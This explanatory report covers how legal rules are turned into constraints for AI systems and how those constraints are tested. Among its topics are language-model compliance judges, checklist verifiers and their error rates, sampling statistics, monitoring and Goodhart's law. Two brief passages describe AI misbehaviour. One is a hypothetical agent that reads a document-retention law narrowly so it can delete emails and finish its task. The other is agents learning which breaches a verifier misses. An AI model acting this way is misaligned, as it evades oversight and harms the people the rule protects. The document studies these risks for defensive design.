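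Models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the later model o3 earned several A+ grades. They also describe a study in which models and human jurors, when judging negligence, both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should count for more. This suggests that models can imitate ordinary judgements of reasonableness, but it doesn't settle whether they should, since a machine may be able to take precautions that people cannot.

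### Objections to reading the rule directly

A model that interprets a rule can reach different verdicts on different runs, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If it detects a certain breach 90 per cent of the time, two people who commit that breach in exactly the same way would receive different verdicts in 18 per cent of cases. Taking the majority of three independent runs would raise detection to about 97 per cent, but repetition does not help if the model misreads the rule every time. Checklist graders vary too, though a narrow question leaves less room for variation.

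Nobody can prove that such a model will comply. The safe-distance proof works because the formula defines exactly what it allows, whereas people know how a model reads a rule only from the cases they have observed. Kolt and colleagues accept that developers may have to settle for a probability of compliance. An agency that made a million decisions a year with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still make 1,000 errors.

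An agent with a task to finish also has a reason to interpret the rule in a way that lets it finish. Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete old emails, and the law forbids destroying documents relevant to a "pending" investigation. The agent knows that investigators have made enquiries but have not opened a formal case. It could decide that no investigation is pending and delete the emails. *Law-Following AI* allows agents to take some legal risk, so it matters who estimates that risk. A separate model that gains nothing from completing the task would be a better judge, provided that nobody trains the agent to win that model's approval.

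The opposite danger is applying rules too strictly. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI pointed out that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could result in rules being applied more strictly than legislators ever expected.

### The difficulty of checking many ambiguous rules

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, raises a mathematical objection. Before a model can follow a set of principles, it needs a reading under which they are consistent with one another. Young's example has three principles with two possible meanings each:

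- **Be helpful**: do what users ask, or serve their best interests.
- **Be honest**: state no falsehoods, or actively correct misconceptions.
- **Protect privacy**: share no data externally, or do not record conversations.

Some definitions rule out others. If being helpful means doing what users ask, the chatbot needs the conversation history, so privacy cannot mean keeping no record. If honesty means correcting misconceptions, helpfulness must mean serving the user's best interests, because users may not want to be corrected. Of the eight combinations of definitions, five satisfy both constraints.

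Each additional ambiguous term doubles the number of possible combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any combination is consistent is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed reading, but no known method quickly finds a consistent one in every case. The proof starts with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about true-or-false variables, and turns each variable into an ambiguous term and each logical condition into a constraint on meanings. A fast solution to Young's problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

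Young concludes that a model that answers complex questions of this kind within seconds cannot be checking its principles completely. He applies the same reasoning to constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites responses according to written principles, and argues that the resulting training data rest on good guesses rather than a full check.

Like Stenseke's results on moral machines, the theorem concerns the worst case. A dozen principles with two meanings each make 4,096 combinations, which a computer can search almost instantly, and programs often solve much larger problems of this type. The theorem also doesn't determine which consistent reading is right. All five readings in the example are consistent, but they lead to very different chatbots.

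Checklists avoid the difficulty only if somebody has fixed what their terms mean. Once people have chosen one meaning for each principle, a computer only needs to test that choice against the constraints, rather than search through combinations of meanings. The result therefore supports settling ambiguous terms in advance more than it supports using checklists.

### How accurately models judge compliance

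Real systems have to obey far more than three principles. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 2,000 legal provisions applied to a New York City chatbot that had given businesses wrong advice on matters such as tips and evictions. They built a small model, the VFM, to check many criteria at once. It processes the conversation once, then evaluates each criterion separately, so the criteria cannot affect one another. For each criterion, the model estimates whether the response satisfies it, violates it or is not covered by it. The VFM can check 1,000 criteria against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds on a single high-end chip.

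The table compares larger general-purpose models with the 4-billion-parameter version, which was trained further for each task. "Correct alarms" is the share of reported breaches that were real.

| Test | VFM: breaches found | VFM: correct alarms | Larger model: breaches found | Larger model: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations, familiar regulations | 87% | 84% | 78% | 83% |
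| Invented conversations, both familiar and new regulations | 73% | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| Real insurance calls | 75% | 82% | 86% | 60% |
| Conversations with a list of rules | 95% | 83% | 89% | 96% |

The larger model is GPT-5.4 in the first three tests and Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in the last. The comparison in the first row favors the VFM, because its training examples showed when each regulation counts as applicable in the test, while GPT-5.4 had to infer this. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.4.

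The most worrying result came from the insurance calls, the most realistic test, where the VFM marked 19 per cent of the actual violations as satisfied, usually with high confidence. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the VFM is better suited to monitoring, with doubtful cases sent to a stronger judge, than to enforcement on its own.

People disagreed about the criteria as well. Three of the researchers labelled 75 items from the first test. Each pair agreed on 88 to 92 per cent of items when they only had to decide whether a response satisfied a criterion. Agreement fell to 65 to 73 per cent when they also had to distinguish violations from criteria that did not apply. Most of these disagreements disappeared once the labellers could see the conditions under which each regulation applies. A checklist that omits such conditions will therefore produce disagreement even among careful readers.

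### Whole rules against split questions

The last test in the table allows a direct comparison of the two methods. Each of its 543 conversations comes with about 14 rules, and the judge must decide whether any was broken. GPT-5.4 had already split the rules into simple questions, an average of 1.5 per rule. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of breaches found with the share of alarms that were correct.

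| Judge | Whole rules | Split questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.922 | 0.807 |
| An earlier VFM, 4 billion parameters | 0.727 | 0.850 |

Splitting the rules helped the small model and hurt the large one. This fits the history of the method. OpenAI's researchers chose simple statements in 2024 because they had found models more accurate on narrow questions than on a whole policy. It is too early to conclude that large models never need checklists, because the comparison covers only two models and one test. The wording may also have caused the harm, rather than the splitting, since changing rules to questions made Gemma less likely to report any breach.

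Splitting a rule into questions can also change what it requires. Pitis and colleagues had a language model and a person with legal training divide part of the instructions for Anthropic's model Claude into six questions. Under the instructions, Claude should try in ambiguous cases to ensure that the person "is happy and is approaching things in a healthy way". The corresponding question is whether the response makes "some attempt" to do so. A stock sentence such as "I hope you're looking after yourself" might pass, though few readers of the original instruction would consider it enough.

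### Combining the two

Rule-based rewards already combine a checklist with a broader judgement. The checklist penalises faults that a grader can recognise, such as lecturing, and the reward model scores the rest of the response. When Mu and colleagues dropped the reward model's score for safety-related prompts, the chatbot refused slightly more safe requests.

In another setup, Pitis and colleagues use the VFM to check every question and pick the three rules most likely to have been broken, and Gemma then reads the original text of those three. This raised F1 to 0.946, higher than either model achieved alone. The gain came from long lists. With 21 to 40 questions, the combination scored 0.952 and Gemma alone scored 0.898, but with 10 questions or fewer, Gemma alone did better, scoring 0.944 against 0.930. A large model seems to judge a whole rule well when it does not have to consider dozens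 of others at the same time.

The shortlist worked because it always contained the broken rule. When the researchers gave Gemma three randomly chosen rules instead, F1 fell to 0.675. The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because no conversation broke more than one rule. On the insurance calls, where most faulty calls broke several, the three criteria ranked highest by the VFM included at least one that had actually been violated 93 per cent of the time.

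A cheaper design sends the large model only the conversations on which the small model's verdict is uncertain. On the test with lists of rules, sending Gemma a quarter of the conversations worked as well as having it read them all. The design worked much less well on the insurance calls, because the VFM gave most of its wrong verdicts with high confidence. Reviewing the 30 per cent of calls with the most uncertain verdicts raised the share of faulty calls caught only from 84.7 to 87.4 per cent. An operator using this design therefore also needs to review some of the calls that the small model passes with high confidence. Agents trained to satisfy the verifier could worsen the problem by learning which breaches it misses, and Pitis and colleagues have not tested for this.

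Some rules do not need a language model judge of either kind. If a company can state a condition exactly, such as who may cancel a booking, a formal policy can block a prohibited action before it takes effect. The language models then judge matters such as tone, relevance and reasonableness, for which nobody has an exact condition.

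## How to test whether a substitute still serves the rule

After building a substitute constraint, whether a formula or questions for a language model, engineers have to find out how far it departs from the rule. The tests below are in the order an engineer would use them. The early ones need only the text of the rule and some cases, while the later ones need a system in use.

### Have several people encode the rule separately

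An easy first test is to give the same rule to several programmers working separately, run their programs on the same data and see where the results differ. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tried this with a speed limit. They gave 52 programmers the speeds a car had recorded on a commute of about an hour, and each programmer wrote a program to issue mock tickets.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes three groups of programmers who were asked to automate speeding tickets. One had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023) gives 498 tickets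 for the "letter" group and one for the "intent" group, although the driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 mph.

Even a bright-line rule such as a speed limit can be turned into programs that give very different results. Suppose a car records its speed once a second, and the driver does 57 mph in a 55 mph zone for eight minutes. A program that treats every reading as an offence issues 480 tickets. A program that treats the whole stretch as one offence issues a single ticket, and one that tolerates an extra 5 mph issues none. The speed limit alone doesn't determine which is right. Hills can also push the car over the limit even when the cruise control is set to it.

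Wherever the programs disagree, somebody has to choose between the readings before the system goes into use. The comparison can also show that a literal reading is unacceptable. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption for herself. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislators wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officials would be lenient and use discretion.

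Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because people can share a mistake. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 small teams to turn part of US bankruptcy law into an advice program. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The extract covered three kinds of debt that bankruptcy generally does not cancel: debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and student loans (with an exception for "undue hardship"). A correct program has to assess each debt separately, and only two of the 15 did, one from each type of team.

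Several teams misread the law as letting people escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Comparing two programs with the same misreading would not have revealed the error. But the three kinds of debt can combine in only eight ways, so a lawyer could have checked every combination by hand.

The law students recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, while no team without a law student did. But five of the six teams with a law student then made the test stricter than the courts do. Many of the law students replaced the courts' phrase "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, which a program can compare with an income, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who live above that line. A team that wants a computable rule may therefore make it too strict even when the team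 includes someone who knows the law.

In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program. The mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the law together, and its law student learned enough about the code to write instructions in a form similar to it. Hublet and colleagues recommend this kind of collaboration, with a lawyer and a programmer drafting the formal rules together. The bankruptcy teams were small and had only a few hours, so a company with years to refine its software might do better.

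### Test against decided cases and expert labels

Once there is a program to test, engineers can run it on cases that courts have decided or experts have labelled. They should count over-restriction and under-restriction separately. Suppose experts label 200 cases, and the constraint gives these results:

| Expert label | Constraint allows | Constraint forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 180 lawful cases | 171 | 9 |
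| 20 unlawful cases | 6 | 14 |

The constraint agrees with the experts in 92.5 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 90 per cent that a program allowing every action would score. It also allows 30 per cent of the unlawful actions.

Complaints and lawsuits are a poor replacement for this count. In *When Robots Make Legal Mistakes*, Morse (2019) points out that nobody is likely to challenge a company's software for complying too much or a government's software for demanding too little. A tax program that makes its users pay slightly more than they owe could run for years without a dispute, so engineers have to look for such errors themselves.

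The labels can also be wrong. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports an experiment in which 61 US federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The researchers varied the applicable law and found at best weak evidence that it influenced the decisions. A single verdict may therefore depend more on the judge than on the rule. It is safer to have several experts label each case without seeing one another's answers, and to report how often they disagree. If two lawyers agree on only 85 per cent of cases, a program that matches one of them 95 per cent of the time has probably learned that lawyer's habits.

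Random cases are often easy, so engineers should also test cases near the boundary, where the constraint's answer changes. They can take a decided case and alter one fact at a time. If the constraint uses the poverty line to test for hardship, a family of four with an income of $29,900 might qualify for relief, while the same family with $30,100 would not. An expert can compare the two versions and judge whether the answer should change there. The expert can then add facts that a judge would consider but the constraint leaves out, such as a sick child or a high rent.

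The engineer chose the cases for their difficulty, so the search can find faults but cannot be used to estimate how often the constraint fails. That estimate requires a random sample.

### Sample random cases, and know when sampling is hopeless

Suppose a reviewer checks n random actions that the system has taken and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample:

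p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in what statisticians call the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a breach, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the breach rate is under 1 per cent. A system that takes a million actions a year could still commit almost 10,000 breaches.

| Clean cases | Breach rate is below | Possible breaches in a million actions |
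|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If the reviewer finds one breach, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. An engineer who repairs the fault cannot delete the breach and keep the other 299 cases as a clean sample, because the repair changed the system.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will work. Even then, the sample can miss a small group. If one customer in 1,000 uses a particular language, a sample of 300 customers has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. The reviewer should therefore draw separate samples from groups for which the system might do worse. The reviewer should also sample the actions that the system refused, to measure over-restriction.

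For rare harms, the required sample becomes too large to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from a rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. They argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer, which raises the required distance to 30 billion miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at the same average speed would need about 114 years to cover it.

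Even those distances are too short for 95 per cent confidence. A car that causes one fatal accident per million hours on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million hours without one. By the rule of three, the test needs three times as much driving, or 90 billion miles for the stricter target. Any change to the planning software, even to a single line, could introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again.

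Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones, but someone has to show that the simulator matches reality, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider as hard as validating the car. Even a simulator that perfectly predicts the accidents of one software version may fail on the next, if the new version occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and the simulator doesn't model their confusion. Developers can also tune a car to pass a fixed set of test scenarios. Both kinds of test can find faults, but they cannot establish a rate of one in a billion hours.

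Engineers can reach very low failure rates through proof or through system design. The RSS proof relies on a list of assumptions instead of a count of crashes. Sensing has no such proof, so the Mobileye team proposes using independent sensor systems and testing them on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a failure would imply that each system fails at most about once in 33,000 hours. At that rate, two independent systems would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This estimate depends on independence, but the same fog or software fault may disable both systems.

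### Monitor the operating assumptions

A proof applies only while its assumptions are true, so the system should check them during use. Engineers need a way to measure whether each assumption still holds, and a planned response if it doesn't.

| Assumption | What to log | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | The hardest braking of cars ahead | Increase the safe distance |
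| An agent's monitor receives every use of personal data | Whether it catches test breaches that engineers plant | Suspend the agent's access |
| The guidelines behind a hiring limit still apply | Changes in statutes, guidelines and case law | Ask lawyers whether to keep the limit |

Failed assumptions are usually far more common than the harm they can cause, so they are easier to count. If cars ahead braked harder than the rule assumes once in every 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet of 1,000 cars would record this about twice a day. Engineers could lengthen the safe distance long before enough crashes had occurred to reveal the problem.

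Some developers instead count disengagements, the times a human safety driver has to take over from the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car can avoid disengagements by driving on empty roads, and that near-accidents may not predict the rare, difficult accidents. This objection applies less to monitoring whether the assumptions behind the guarantee hold. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the rule assumes, the guarantee no longer holds, whether or not a crash follows. But a fleet that drives only on empty roads will also see few such cases, so engineers should report failures per hour spent following another vehicle.

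Monitoring cannot cover an assumption that nobody wrote down, and it does not show whether the constraint serves the rule's purpose.

### Measure the outcome with other data

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. His observation, now known as Goodhart's law, is usually put more simply: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this can happen.

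An imperfect measure combines what people want with error, so selecting the highest score also selects for error. This is called regressional Goodhart. A company that tests 100 chatbots and releases the one with the best safety score will usually pick one that was both good and lucky, so a fresh test will probably give it a lower score.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a pattern that holds in ordinary conditions fails at extremes. Drivers who keep longer gaps may have fewer crashes, but if a car tries to keep a 300 m gap in heavy traffic, other vehicles will keep cutting in.

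Changing a measure does not change the outcome if the measure does not cause it. Towns with few speeding tickets may have careful drivers, but telling police to write fewer tickets will not make anyone drive more carefully.

**Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal exploits the measure. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars.

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful gas, a car may emit. Regulators could not monitor every car on the road, so they tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The law also banned such software.

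The cars would have passed further laboratory tests of the same type. The rule of three does not apply here, because the test cases did not represent normal driving and the software could detect when a car was being tested. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU has since added road tests to its approval process.

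An outcome audit can test any substitute in the same way. The auditor takes a random sample of people or events that the system has affected and measures what the rule was meant to achieve, using data that the substitute does not use. This data could be insurers' crash records for a car's following distance, and would have been payslips for income averaging. The auditor should not gain from a good result, and the system's developers should not know in advance which cases the audit will cover.

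Testing for the causal form of Goodhart's law also requires a comparison. If crashes fall after a town introduces automatic speeding tickets, the cause could be better weather or safer cars. Comparing the town with similar ones, or introducing the system in randomly chosen districts first, helps separate the effect of the tickets from these other causes. Both methods are less reliable when crash counts are small. A town that averages 100 crashes a year will typically record between 80 and 120 by chance, so a fall to 90 in the first year is weak evidence that the tickets worked.

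Outcome audits are slow and often expensive, and they seldom show why a system failed. An auditor who finds too many crashes still has to search the logs and labelled cases for the fault. But an audit can catch errors that every earlier test missed, including an interpretation of the rule that all the experts wrongly accepted.

### Decide in advance what will trigger revision

The people who run a system usually have reasons to keep it running, and they can explain away almost any single bad result. They should therefore set the triggers for revision before launch, when nobody knows which ones will be inconvenient. Useful triggers include a change in the law, a failed assumption, a breach rate above a stated level, and an outcome audit that finds no benefit.

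Numerical triggers need some calculation, because people start to ignore a trigger that is too sensitive and causes many false alarms. Suppose reviewers check 300 random actions a month, and the operator accepts a breach rate of 0.1 per cent but not 1 per cent.

| Trigger | Chance of firing in a month at 0.1% | Chance of firing in a month at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one breach | 26% | 95% |
| At least two breaches | 4% | 80% |

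A trigger of one breach a month would raise about three false alarms a year in an acceptable system. Requiring two breaches reduces this to about one every two years and still detects the unacceptable rate in most months. If one breach could kill someone, the operator should investigate every breach despite the false alarms.

The plan also has to name who decides how the rule is coded. Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues concluded from the speeding experiment that even minor coding details can require a decision by someone with rule-making authority. Robohub reports that they advised governments against leaving such details to outside contractors and wanted the code open to inspection. A programmer who chooses a tolerance of 5 mph has in effect changed the speed limit. That choice belongs to the legislature or an agency acting under its authority. For a company's own policy, the choice belongs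 to whoever is authorized to change the policy.

Engineers still need to act quickly, so they could reasonably be allowed to stop the system or tighten the constraint at once, but need the rule-maker's approval to loosen it. Tightening can also harm people, for instance by denying them a benefit, and the harm may get little notice. An emergency restriction should therefore expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the rule-maker confirms it. The plan should also state what happens in the meantime, because a welfare office that switches off its software still has to pay people.

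As a more general safeguard, Hartzog and colleagues want an agency that automates one part of law enforcement, such as detecting offences, to preserve human judgement in another, such as deciding whom to punish. This takes time and money, and human discretion can be biased, but it gives someone a chance to notice 498 tickets for one drive before the agency sends them.

### A procedure and its records

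The steps below combine these tests. A regulator or court will often see only the records, so engineers should date each record, note which software version it covers and keep unfavourable results.

| Step | What to do | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the rule | Write down the target rule, its purpose, the formal interpretation and the operating assumptions | Who accepted the interpretation, who chose each number, and all legal advice, including advice against the design |
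| 2. Set the triggers | Before launch, fix the acceptable error rates, the events that require revision and the person who decides | The signed plan, with reasons for each threshold |
| 3. Encode separately | Have at least three teams of lawyers and programmers encode the rule, then compare their programs on the same cases | Every case on which the programs differed, and who settled it |
| 4. Test labelled cases | Count both kinds of error and vary one fact at a time near the boundary | The cases, the experts' separate labels, their rate of disagreement and both error rates |
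| 5. Sample or prove | Sample random cases if the acceptable breach rate is high enough to measure, and otherwise use a proof or independent safeguards | How the reviewers drew the sample, its size, the breaches and the resulting limit, or the proof and its assumptions |
| 6. Monitor | Log failed assumptions and plant test breaches | Each failure, its duration and the system's response |
| 7. Audit outcomes | Measure the rule's purpose with independent data and a comparison group | The source of the data, who paid for the audit and the full results |
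| 8. Revise | Apply the triggers and decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the constraint | Each trigger that fired, the decision, the reasons and any remedy for people affected |

If the law changes, or courts begin to read it differently, the engineer should return to step 1. If the software changes, the engineer should return to step 4 unless a proof covers the new version. If an audit finds harm even though the system satisfied its constraint, the engineer should return to step 1 and reconsider the interpretation before adjusting any numbers.
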